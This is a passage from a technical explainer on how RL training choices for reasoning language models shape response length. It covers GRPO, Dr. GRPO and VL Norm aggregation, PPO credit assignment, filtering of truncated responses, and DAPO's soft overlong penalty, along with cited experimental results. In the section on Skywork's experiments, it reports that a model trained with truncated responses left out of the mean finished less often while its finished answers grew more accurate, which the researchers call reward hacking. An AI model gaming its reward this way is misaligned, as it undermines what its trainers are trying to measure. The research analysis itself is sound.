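The original Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, also averaged 0.662. On average, the rule with the length bias beat both rules designed to remove it. Nearly all the difference came from Countdown, where GRPO led Dr. GRPO by an average of 0.034. On mathematics the lead was 0.002, and the 7B model did slightly worse with GRPO's rule than with the other two. On Countdown, responses often ran past the cap of 3,072 tokens, and these overlong responses dominated the gradient. With DAPO's or Dr. GRPO's rule, entropy typically spiked during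 training, and accuracy often dropped suddenly at the same time. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens for the 3B model did not change the rules' ranking on Countdown.

The variance explanation fits these results but conflicts with *DAPO*'s claim that a token-level loss makes training more stable. He and colleagues cite the developers of GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a vision-language model, who also found per-response averaging more stable. Other differences between the training recipes may explain part of the disagreement. DAPO added its token-level loss after introducing a penalty for overlong responses, so responses like those that caused trouble on Countdown may have been less of a problem in its training. He and colleagues also compared accuracy, so their results don't show whether GRPO's wrong answers were longer than necessary.

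VL Norm, their own rule, gives each response's summed gradient the weight

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{|y_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}|y_j|^{-\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, ΔL Normalization is the same as Dr. GRPO's aggregation. With $\alpha = 1$, it has the lowest variance of any weighted average under He and colleagues' assumptions. Its weights always add up to $1/M$, whereas GRPO's total weight shrinks as responses grow. He and colleagues blame this shrinkage for GRPO's slower progress late in training.

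The VL Norm paper calls its method unbiased for every $\alpha$, but the method can still have a length bias. At $\alpha = 1$, a token in a 200-token response counts four times as much as one in an 800-token response, as under GRPO. The proof assumes that a response's expected gradient doesn't depend on its length, so any weights with the right total give the right average. This assumption can't hold for the decision to stop, because in the simple stopping model a correct short response raises the probability of stopping and a correct long one lowers it. Weighting by inverse length therefore reduces noise but keeps the incentive that Dr. GRPO was meant to remove.

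Intermediate values of $\alpha$ balance the two, and the best value depended on the task. On Countdown, $\alpha = 1$ scored higher than $\alpha = 0.75$ for both models. On mathematics, $\alpha = 0.75$ scored higher than $\alpha = 1$, with 0.517 versus 0.506 for the 3B model and 0.592 versus 0.590 for the 7B model. He et al. suggest that long responses to mathematics problems contain more information worth learning, which would justify accepting some of their noise.

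## Other causes of longer responses in reasoning training

Responses also grew under Dr. GRPO, which has no length divisor, so GRPO's loss can't be the only reason that reasoning models produce longer responses. Longer reasoning sometimes solves more problems. PPO's way of assigning credit to tokens can make a model less likely to stop, some responses become repetitive, and most rewards don't penalize extra tokens.

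### R1-Zero's growing responses

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a reward that gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. The reward did not depend on what the reasoning contained or how long it was. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the average response to the training problems grew steadily longer, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model also began to reconsider its own work. In the best-known example, it stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that this was an "aha moment", and went back over its steps.

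Early commentary often repeated DeepSeek's explanation that the model had learned to use more thinking time. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, says that reflection arises spontaneously as the number of tokens grows. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes only that length and accuracy rose together, and that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark reconsideration.

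DeepSeek's results on MATH fit the thinking-time explanation, since extra reasoning should help most on hard problems. Accuracy on the three easier levels quickly reached 90 to 95 percent and stayed there. It rose from about 78 to 95 percent on level 4 and from about 55 to 90 percent on level 5, the hardest. But the easier levels had little room left to improve, so almost any kind of progress would have produced this pattern.

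DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. If this is a raw count, it may be a poor measure of reflection, because longer texts tend to contain more of any given word, and R1-Zero's answers to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the length cap at step 8,200, which may partly explain the surge.

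Some self-checking was present before reinforcement learning began. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" in its solutions. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model, but its reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. Checking could still help even if it appears mostly in wrong answers, because a model probably checks more on difficult problems, which it also fails more often.

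### How PPO assigns credit

Unlike GRPO, PPO can give each token in a response a different advantage. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes responses longer when rewards are negative. PPO's second network estimates the expected reward $V_t$ just before each token $t$. The error in that estimate is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

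where the reward $r_t$ is zero for every token except the last, and the estimate after the last token is zero. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual way to turn these errors into advantages, computes

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{|y|-t} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in LD-DPO, lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.95. It works like a discount, because an error counts less for tokens that come further before it.

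If the estimates barely change along the response, only the last error matters. Call it $R$, the final reward minus the last estimate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 14 places before the end gets about half of $R$, and a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6 percent of it. In a long response, the advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, whatever the length. If the loss averages over the response's tokens, it is then approximately

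$$\mathcal{L} \approx -\frac{R}{|y|\,(1-\lambda)}$$

A wrong response with $R = -0.5$ has a loss of 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000, so the longer response has the lower loss. For a correct response with $R = +0.5$, the losses are -0.01 and -0.001, so the shorter response has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO lengthens responses when most rewards are negative and shortens them when most are positive.

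Their theorem depends on both $\lambda$ and averaging the loss over the response. Without averaging, the loss would be about $-20R$ at any length, and with averaging at $\lambda = 1$, it would be about $-R$ at any length. Liu and colleagues found that common PPO software does average over the response, so the theorem describes real training. But because the effect depends on this averaging, it is more a related form of GRPO's length bias than a separate cause.

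A lower loss on long responses also doesn't prove that training moves toward them, because the optimiser follows the gradient. The simple stopping model from the previous section gives a better argument, and it works without the averaging. With a stopping probability of $q$, one response changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to

$$A_{|y|} - q\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} A_t$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this equals $R(1 - q|y|)$, which averages to zero because responses average $1/q$ tokens. At $\lambda = 0.95$ it is about $R(1 - 20q)$, or $0.98R$ if responses average 1,000 tokens. A negative $R$ then makes stopping less likely after nearly every response, because it mainly penalizes the last few dozen tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, and barely affects the many earlier decisions to keep writing.

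The pressure disappears if the second network predicts the reward correctly. On problems that always earn −0.5, an accurate network would predict −0.5, and $R$ would be zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions adjust too slowly for this, because they start near zero and a penalty holds them close to their earlier values. The effect's strength should therefore depend on how well a run trains this network. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 has a drawback, since errors in the estimates can then add up over the whole response and destabilise training.

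### Unsolvable problems and solvable ones

To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response received a reward of −0.5. Under PPO, the loss fell as responses grew longer, and the researchers call this direct evidence that minimising the loss drives length. The correlation is weaker evidence than that, because under the formula above the loss falls whenever responses grow, whatever the cause. However, the growth can't have come from rewarding reasoning that worked, because no response earned a reward for being right.

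Under GRPO, training on four unsolvable problems instead shortened the model's outputs to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL term trained the model. Without that term, the model would have learned nothing from these problems.

Training on problems that the model sometimes solved shortened its responses under both algorithms. The researchers built three sets of four AIME problems, which the model solved in 37.5, 25 and 16 percent of attempts before training. On each set, length fell as accuracy rose. Xiao and colleagues had found that training on hard problems lengthened responses, so a low success rate alone doesn't determine whether responses grow or shrink. The starting model may explain the difference. On AIME 2024, this model's wrong answers averaged 14,269 tokens and its correct ones 7,462, so favouring correct answers would have shortened its responses under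 almost any loss.

Fatemi and colleagues therefore propose a second phase of training on problems that the model can sometimes solve. They trained two R1-Distill models with PPO on eight problems from MATH's hardest level. They tested the models before and after this training, including on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and engineering.

| Benchmark | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
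|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

The paper reports that accuracy held steady or improved, which is true of the average over the four benchmarks. On mathematics, though, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons, a small loss for removing 37 to 63 percent of the tokens. The gain on MMLU-STEM may have come partly from formatting, because the reward was −1 for any response that didn't box its answer.

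### Gibberish, repetition and entropy

Some long responses contain no extra reasoning. *DAPO* links the gibberish and repetition in ByteDance's longest samples to high entropy. At high entropy, a model samples unlikely tokens more often, and one such token can derail the rest of the text. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of derailing a response, about 10 percent of 1,000-token responses and 63 percent of 10,000-token responses would derail. A derailed response may never reach a final answer, where a model normally stops, so it tends to continue until it reaches the length cap.

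Entropy and length rose together in ByteDance's runs with per-response averaging, but the curves don't show which caused which. Gibberish has high entropy and takes up many tokens, so a few such responses could raise both averages. But lower entropy isn't always better. In ByteDance's first runs, entropy collapsed until some groups of responses were nearly identical. In later runs, a slow rise in entropy accompanied better accuracy.

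Too little randomness can also cause repetition. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reasoning models repeat themselves more under greedy decoding, where they always choose the most probable token. Fatemi and colleagues also found that, with greedy decoding, the original 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH-500 dropped from about 84 percent to 70, while the model from the second training phase stayed at 81. Repetition may partly explain this difference, since the later model's shorter responses gave it less opportunity to get stuck in a loop.

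The damage from bad long responses may depend on the starting model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's per-response averaging. Training was unstable, and the model's wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with the same averaging was stable. They point to the spread in length among responses to the same prompt. Early in training, the standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean length for the base model and 0.45 times for the distilled one. Dividing by length therefore gave the base model's responses per-token weights that varied much more.

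Length can also fall for technical reasons. When Nohara and colleagues updated Qwen3-1.7B-Base 16 times on each batch of responses, its responses became shorter and its accuracy declined. With one update per batch, responses kept growing and accuracy stayed stable. The extra updates had widened the gap between the token probabilities computed by the sampling software and the training software. *DAPO* reports that length can also stagnate or decline for long periods of training, and its researchers monitored length alongside validation accuracy to detect problems.

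### Rewards that charge nothing for length

R1-Zero's reward and DAPO's basic reward both ignore length, so a model can make another attempt or check its work without a penalty for the extra tokens. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 60 percent of the time, and a 400-token check corrects 5 percent of the wrong answers and spoils 1 percent of the right ones. Checking every answer would raise accuracy from 60 to 61.4 percent, so training would encourage it. If a correct answer added 1 to the reward and each token subtracted 0.0001, the check would add 0.014 on average through better accuracy but subtract 0.04 for length, so training would discourage it.

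Even without a length penalty, a check can lower the expected reward. If the first attempt were right 95 percent of the time, the same check would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, and training would discourage it. A check that never changes the answer doesn't affect the reward, so training wouldn't push the model to drop it.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one update can reinforce a pointless check as much as the step that solved the problem. If the check doesn't affect the reward, these effects should cancel out over many samples. Response length is more likely to grow steadily when checking helps on hard problems and the model carries it over to easy ones.

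Penalizing length also has risks. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a per-token penalty can teach a model to give up early, since a short failure is penalized less than a long one. The other standard method multiplies the final reward by a discount factor for every token before it. With a factor of 0.999, a correct answer 1,000 tokens away keeps 37 percent of its value, but one 10,000 tokens away keeps less than 0.01 percent, so the model would have almost no incentive to start a long solution.

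### Whether longer responses are more accurate

Correct answers are usually shorter than wrong ones. Fatemi and colleagues found this on MATH-500 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (3,518 tokens for correct answers, 11,519 for wrong ones) and for Phi-4, a model not built for long reasoning (529 and 1,107). They suggest that a longer response gives the model more chances to reach a dead end it can't recover from. But question difficulty could create the same correlation, as it could for R1-Zero, even if extra reasoning always helped.

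Comparing one model's responses to the same question controls for difficulty. Nohara and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Su and colleagues that did this and found more errors among both very short and very long responses. Errors may still be causing the length, because a response that goes wrong early can become long while the model looks for the mistake. Nohara and colleagues also cite Ghosal and colleagues, who made a fixed model reason for longer and found that accuracy could fall. This is evidence that length affects accuracy, although text that a model is forced to add may be worse than text it would have added anyway.

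Rewarding length during training can also make responses longer. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes trying this on instruction-tuned vision-language models whose responses had stayed short and trivial. Before the reward was added, responses had shortened sharply early in training while accuracy improved. The reward increased length substantially but hardly changed accuracy. Growth in length was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for progress on that task. However, a length reward encourages filler, so the test provides little evidence about useful reasoning.

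Nohara and colleagues ran a broader test by training many versions of the same models with different pressures on length. They used mathematics problems to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, and also trained the first of these on code. All runs for a given model and task had the same number of steps and a cap of about 16,000 tokens. Two baselines had no length penalty and used the averaging rules of GRPO and DAPO. The other runs used three controls at several strengths:

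- RLOO-LP lowers the reward of a correct response according to its length relative to other correct responses to the same problem.
- ALP charges for every token, in proportion to the share of responses that solve the problem. With 16 responses per problem, a token costs 15 times as much if 15 are correct as if only one is.
- DRPO gives shorter correct responses more weight, but training still reinforces every correct response, however long.

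R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which received all three controls on mathematics, was most accurate at an intermediate response length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on the code benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP scored 24.7 percent with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5 percent with responses of more than 12,000.

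The pattern was weaker elsewhere. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best ALP version. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four benchmarks, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen models, from 27.4 to 35.6 percent for the 1.7B model and from 13.3 to 21.5 percent for the 4B model. The best length therefore seems to depend on the problems as well as the model, and longer responses help on harder problems.

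These comparisons come closer to showing an effect of length than comparing right and wrong answers does, because every version answers the same questions, but they still don't isolate length. For example, ALP also penalizes long wrong responses, so it may improve accuracy by discouraging rambling. Each point on the curve is a separately trained model, which adds noise. Less training doesn't explain the low accuracy of the shortest responses, because strong penalties still did worse when all versions had the same computing time.

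Nohara and colleagues tried to explain the peak by sampling 16 or 64 responses per problem and finding the most common answer. "Mode accuracy" is the share of problems on which that answer is correct, and "mode leakage" is the average share of responses that give a different answer. The table shows an invented example with two problems.

| | Shorter responses | Longer responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, correct responses | 90% | 70% |
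| Problem B, correct responses | 30% (50% agree on a wrong answer) | 45% (the rest are scattered) |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 57.5% |
| Mode accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mode leakage | 30% | 42.5% |

When responses were short, the real models often had no dominant answer, and their most common answer was wrong more often. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. Past the length at which accuracy peaked, this added variation lowered accuracy more than the better common answer raised it. Long reasoning could therefore improve a majority vote over many responses while making a single response less reliable.

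This account describes the errors but doesn't explain why long responses stray. If the most common answer becomes correct more often while average accuracy falls, the responses almost have to be more scattered. Endless repetition could be one cause. Nohara and colleagues raised the evaluation limit for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, and the share of truncated responses hardly changed. They conclude that truncation wasn't the main reason for the decline. The test shows that few responses were close to finishing at 32,000 tokens, but it doesn't rule out repetition, because responses stuck in a loop would fail at either limit.

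In experiments by Nohara and colleagues, responses ended up longer with a fourth control, GFPO, than with no control. GFPO samples 16 responses per problem and trains only on the eight shortest. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the model kept producing long failures because the filter removed them before training could penalise them.

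## Truncated responses: punish them or leave them out

As with GFPO's filter, engineers who cap response length in ordinary GRPO have to decide whether training should penalise long failures, in this case responses cut off before they reach an answer.

Training runs usually score a truncated response as wrong. The checking program finds no final answer, so it gives the response the same reward as a finished but incorrect one, even if the reasoning was sound and nearly complete. *DAPO* calls this reward noise and argues that it can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. Lower length caps make the problem more common. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens to save computing, and acknowledges that this may have pushed the model away from long responses.

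### What the cap does to the rest of the group

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem under a cap of 8,192 tokens. Four finish with the right answer, two with a wrong one, and two hit the cap but would have reached the right answer with another 2,000 tokens.

Under a higher cap, six of the eight responses would earn a reward of 1. The mean reward would be 0.75, and the advantage would be +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. Under the actual cap, two of those six are truncated and earn 0, so the mean is 0.5, the four remaining right answers get +1, and the other four responses get −1. Training now discourages two responses that would have been right. It also reinforces the shorter right answers almost twice as strongly and penalizes the two real mistakes less.

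Engineers can instead drop truncated responses from the loss, which is overlong filtering, or shape the reward so that it depends on length as well as correctness. Filtering works as follows:

1. Sample the group and mark every response that reached the cap without an end-of-sequence token.
2. Score all the responses, counting the marked ones as wrong.
3. Compute the group's mean and standard deviation, either from all the responses or only from the finished ones.
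4. Set the advantages of the marked responses to zero, or remove their tokens from the loss.
5. Update the model on the rest.

Implementations differ on the third step. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* (2026), a report on training a programming model, describes computing the advantages first and then overriding those of truncated responses with zero, so they still count in the mean. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes excluding incomplete responses from training and using only the completed ones. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open reasoning models, tests both versions. For the example group, the choices give these advantages:

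| Response | Higher cap | Scored as wrong | Filtered, kept in the mean | Filtered, left out of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four finished and right | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Two finished and wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Two truncated | +0.58 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth step also involves choosing whether to count truncated tokens in the loss's divisor. With a token-level loss, setting a response's advantage to zero leaves its tokens in the divisor. If the six finished responses average 3,000 tokens, they contain 18,000 in total, and the two truncated ones contain 16,384. Each finished token then counts about half as much as it would if the truncated tokens were removed. The filter therefore also lowers the effective learning rate when many responses hit the cap.

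### What each treatment teaches about stopping

Giving a truncated response a negative advantage makes the model less likely to continue at every position, and so more likely to stop. It also makes each step of any sound reasoning in the response less likely. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss removes both effects, but it can still encourage the model to finish, depending on whether the group's mean reward includes them.

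For a single problem, let $p$ be the probability that a response finishes under the cap, and $a$ the accuracy of the responses that do. If truncated responses earn 0, the expected reward is $pa$. Training can therefore raise the reward by finishing more often or by answering better, as the Skywork report points out. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, work out what filtering does to these two incentives in PPO. The same algebra applies to GRPO with a large group, if we leave out the division by the standard deviation and use a constant length divisor. The expected updates are

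$$\text{scored as wrong:}\quad p\,\big(\nabla a + a\,\nabla \log p\big)$$

$$\text{filtered, kept in the mean:}\quad p\,\big(\nabla a + (1-p)\,a\,\nabla \log p\big)$$

$$\text{filtered, left out of the mean:}\quad p\,\nabla a$$

All three updates contain the same term for improving answers, $\nabla a$, but they weight the term for finishing, $\nabla \log p$, differently. Scoring truncated responses as wrong gives the finishing term full weight, and leaving them out of the mean removes it. When filtered responses stay in the mean, the term's weight is proportional to the truncation rate, so it has 40 percent of its full weight when 40 percent of responses are truncated and only 5 percent when 5 percent are. This version should therefore discourage truncation when it is common but have little effect when it is rare.

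On a problem that the model never solves under the cap, $a$ is zero and every response earns the same reward, so none of the three updates encourages finishing. Reward shaping can change this. If truncated responses earn $c$ less than finished wrong ones, the first update becomes $p\,(\nabla a + (a+c)\,\nabla \log p)$, which encourages finishing even when the model can't find the answer. The model may then learn to stop early on problems that needed more work.

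### DAPO's gain from filtering

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *DAPO*. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30 percent on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO and 36 percent once overlong filtering was added, the largest gain of any step except dynamic sampling. This six-point gain is well above the evaluation noise that Mu and colleagues measured, though separate training runs can differ by more than that.

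The paper also claims that filtering made training significantly more stable. The evidence is a plot of accuracy and entropy. Its caption attributes the improvement to "overlong reward shaping", the paper's name for filtering and the soft overlong penalty together, so the plot doesn't clearly separate their effects.

According to verl's *Recipe* page for DAPO (2025), part of the documentation for the training library that ByteDance used, most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without filtering. The paper's table implies otherwise, because it lists filtering as the first of several cumulative additions. Verl's recipe doesn't implement filtering, which the page describes as overlapping somewhat with reward shaping in how the model learns from its longest outputs. Verl's reproduction of the full method reached 52 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 50 in the paper. Filtering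 improved on plain GRPO in DAPO's test, but it evidently isn't necessary once the soft penalty is in place.

### The objection that filtering removes the reason to stop

*Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a blog post by kalomaze ("rollouts" are sampled responses), rejects verl's claim that the penalty and the filter overlap. A penalty lowers the reward of long responses, which trains the model to avoid them, whereas a filter only removes them from training. With a filter, training optimises only the responses that finish, but users still see the ones that don't. The post adds that many public implementations of DAPO include the filter but leave out the penalty.

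The essay also objects to keeping filtered responses in the mean, because training then discards a response but still lets it affect the others. This is inconsistent, but it also provides the remaining incentive for the model to finish its responses. The essay's main objection applies in full only when truncated responses are left out of the mean as well.

kalomaze's essay uses Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce R1, as its practical example. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability, then found that benchmark scores fell while training rewards rose. They later reported that increasing the batch from 32 to 128 prompts fixed the problem. kalomaze argues from the same plots that larger batches may only have delayed the collapse, but concedes that there are too many confounding factors to blame the filter. kalomaze suspects the filter because long responses tend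 to come from hard problems, so filtering removes the hard material first. But scoring those responses as wrong could do more damage on hard problems, since training would then discourage long attempts.

Skywork's researchers tested the objection by training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO in three ways, each under an 8K-token cap, and then measuring accuracy on AIME 2024 with a 32K-token limit.

| Treatment | Truncation rate | Training accuracy, all responses | Training accuracy, finished responses |
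|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as wrong | Fell | Rose | Fell sharply early on |
| Filtered, kept in the mean | In between | Rose | Fell sharply early on |
| Filtered, left out of the mean | Rose steadily | Fell | Rose |

The formulas predict this order. With truncated responses left out of the mean, the model's finished responses were more accurate, but it finished less and less often, which the researchers call a form of reward hacking. Under the other two treatments, the accuracy of finished responses fell early in training, but this may not mean that the answers got worse. If the model begins to finish responses to hard problems, those responses enter the average and can lower it.

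At the 32K limit, all three versions had the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Filtering had kept responses longer without making them more accurate, so Skywork left it out of its final recipe. The researchers note that leaving truncated responses out of the mean may have been a handicap, because fewer responses remained to train on at each step as truncation became more common.

Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme version of the same failure in PPO, which uses the prediction of a second network, the critic, where GRPO uses the group mean. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended programming problems with a cap of 32,768 tokens. When they filtered truncated responses out of both the model's updates and the critic's, rewards for finished responses improved, but the truncation rate approached 100 percent. Filtering only the model's updates gave the best results. With no filtering, rewards collapsed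 repeatedly.

Filtering does less well in their wider comparison. The table shows each method's best validation score on the programming benchmark FrontierCS, on AIME 2024 and on Search-R1, a set of question-answering tasks that involve web-style search.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the model's updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |

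Each score comes from a single run. The filtered run on AIME eventually collapsed, as did two of three filtered runs with different critic initialisations on FrontierCS. EasyPPO keeps the filter but changes how the critic learns, and none of its runs collapsed. Much of the remaining instability therefore seems to have come from the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

### Training under a small budget

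The best reply to kalomaze is that a training cap is often temporary. Long responses take a lot of compute to generate, so engineers commonly train under a small cap first and raise it later, and users may allow even more tokens. A model that learned to avoid 20,000-token solutions because the first stage allowed only 8,000 tokens would have learned a limit that doesn't apply to its eventual task.

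Two programming models fit this argument. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder-14B in 2025, capping responses first at 16K tokens and then at 32K. The model card, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, says they filtered out truncated responses, and that this is why the model can use a 64K limit it never had in training. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, was 54 percent at 16K, 58 at 32K and 60.6 at 64K. According to The Decoder's *Deepcoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint*, the model it started from doesn't gain similarly from a larger limit.

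Nous Research followed much the same plan with Qwen3-14B, filtering out truncated responses at caps of 32K and then 40K. Its DAPO-trained version scored 63.35 percent on LiveCodeBench with a 40K limit and 67.87 percent with 80K, while the starting model scored 60.79 percent at both. Nous Research attributes the gain at 80K to not penalizing responses that exceeded the cap.

Neither project trained a version without filtering, so the extra accuracy at larger limits could have come from reinforcement learning in general. NousCoder's training also had the problem that kalomaze warns about: responses quickly filled the available context, and wrong solutions lengthened more than correct ones. This happened with all three objectives that Nous Research tried, including two that weight every token equally. Nous Research lists better control of response length as future work. Filtering may have preserved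 useful long reasoning but also let useless long reasoning grow.

Skywork's results suggest that punishing truncated responses under a small cap needn't do lasting harm. At the start of the first stage for its mathematics model, about 40 percent of responses hit the 8K cap and counted as wrong. By the end of the stage, the average response under a 32K limit had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, while accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed roughly the same. When Skywork raised the cap in later stages, responses grew longer again and accuracy rose.

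In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one copy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 16K throughout and another at 8K until step 540 and at 16K after that. Both reached about 60 percent on AIME 2024. The second copy caught up within roughly 500 steps of the change. Over 1,000 steps, the staged schedule saved about 100 hours of training.

These results resolve the concern about small token budgets for models like Skywork's, which already produced long reasoning when training began and evidently used more tokens than they needed. The same penalty might do more harm to a base model that still has to learn long reasoning. The later gains also followed a first stage that kept truncated responses, so they don't show whether leaving those responses out of that stage would have produced a better final model.

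### What the cap cuts off

Filtering should help more when more of the truncated responses would have reached a right answer. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B and its base version at caps of 8K, 16K and 20K. Filtering brought substantial gains at 8K but little at 20K. Many responses truncated at 8K contained extended reasoning that hadn't gone wrong, while those truncated at 20K were more often repetitive or unable to end. Similarly, Nohara and colleagues found that few of a smaller model's responses that reached 32K tokens would have finished by 64K. DAPO's six-point gain fits this pattern less well, because it came from training with a cap in the higher range.

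*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* also reports a result that counts against kalomaze. The share of the instruction-tuned model's truncated responses that were repetitive and failed to terminate grew without filtering, but fell and stayed low with it. The paper concludes that filtering helped the model learn when to stop. But the share counts only truncated responses, so it can also fall if more responses run past the cap for other reasons, and filtering did make responses longer at 20K. The number of endless responses per hundred samples would be a better test.

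Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also found that the effect of filtering out truncated responses depends on the cap, in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, NVIDIA's report on a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics and code. Filtering clearly helped at caps of 8K and 16K, helped less at 24K, and could reduce accuracy at 32K. They recommend filtering truncated responses early in training and penalising them later. These results contradict DeepCoder's choice to filter at 32K and Skywork's finding that filtering did not improve accuracy even at 8K. Skywork started from a distilled model whose responses were longer than necessary, so a penalty could shorten them without losing much useful reasoning. NVIDIA's researchers started from their own fine-tuned model, whose long responses may have contained more reasoning worth keeping.

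## DAPO's soft penalty for overlong responses

DAPO's soft overlong penalty lowers the reward of every response that comes close to the length cap, including those that finish with the right answer, and the deduction grows with each further token. Scoring truncated responses as wrong, by contrast, affects only responses that hit the cap, while filtering leaves even those unpunished.

### The formula and the published settings

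*DAPO* adds a length term to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here $L_{\max}$ is the maximum generation length and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the width of the ramp. ByteDance set them to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens, so a response of up to 16,384 tokens receives no penalty. Each token after that adds 1/4,096 of a point to the penalty, which reaches a full point at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops.

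The correctness reward is +1 or −1, so the totals work out as follows:

| Response | Correctness | Length term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 12,000 tokens | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Right, 18,432 tokens | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right, finishing at 20,480 tokens | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 12,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, 18,432 tokens | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong or unfinished at 20,480 tokens | −1 | −1 | −2 |

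A correct answer's total reward is at least 0 and a wrong answer's is at most −1, so a correct answer always scores at least one point higher, however short the wrong one is. If correct answers received 1 and wrong ones 0, with the same penalty, that margin could shrink to zero.

The last line of the formula, for responses longer than $L_{\max}$, never applies in ByteDance's setup because generation stops at $L_{\max}$, where the penalty has already reached −1. The line would matter only in a system that let responses run past that limit.

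### What the ramp adds to a hard cap

Suppose a model's correct answers to a problem take between 17,000 and 20,000 tokens. Under a hard cap alone, they all earn +1, and length affects the reward only when an answer hits the cap and earns −1. With the ramp, a 17,000-token answer earns 0.85 and a 20,000-token one earns 0.12, so the model can learn to write shorter answers to this problem before any of them hits the cap.

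The soft penalty also makes truncated responses earn less than finished wrong ones. Under a hard cap, a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens and a response that repeats one line until the cap both earn −1. With the soft penalty, the repetitive response earns −2, so training encourages the model to finish even when it can't find the answer.

The penalty leaves the drop in reward at the cap unchanged at two points. A response that finishes with the right answer at exactly 20,480 tokens earns 0, and one that needed ten more tokens earns −2. Without the penalty, they would have earned +1 and −1. *DAPO* introduces the penalty to reduce reward noise, but a sound response that hits the cap now earns a lower reward than it did before. The penalty can reduce that noise only by making such responses rarer.

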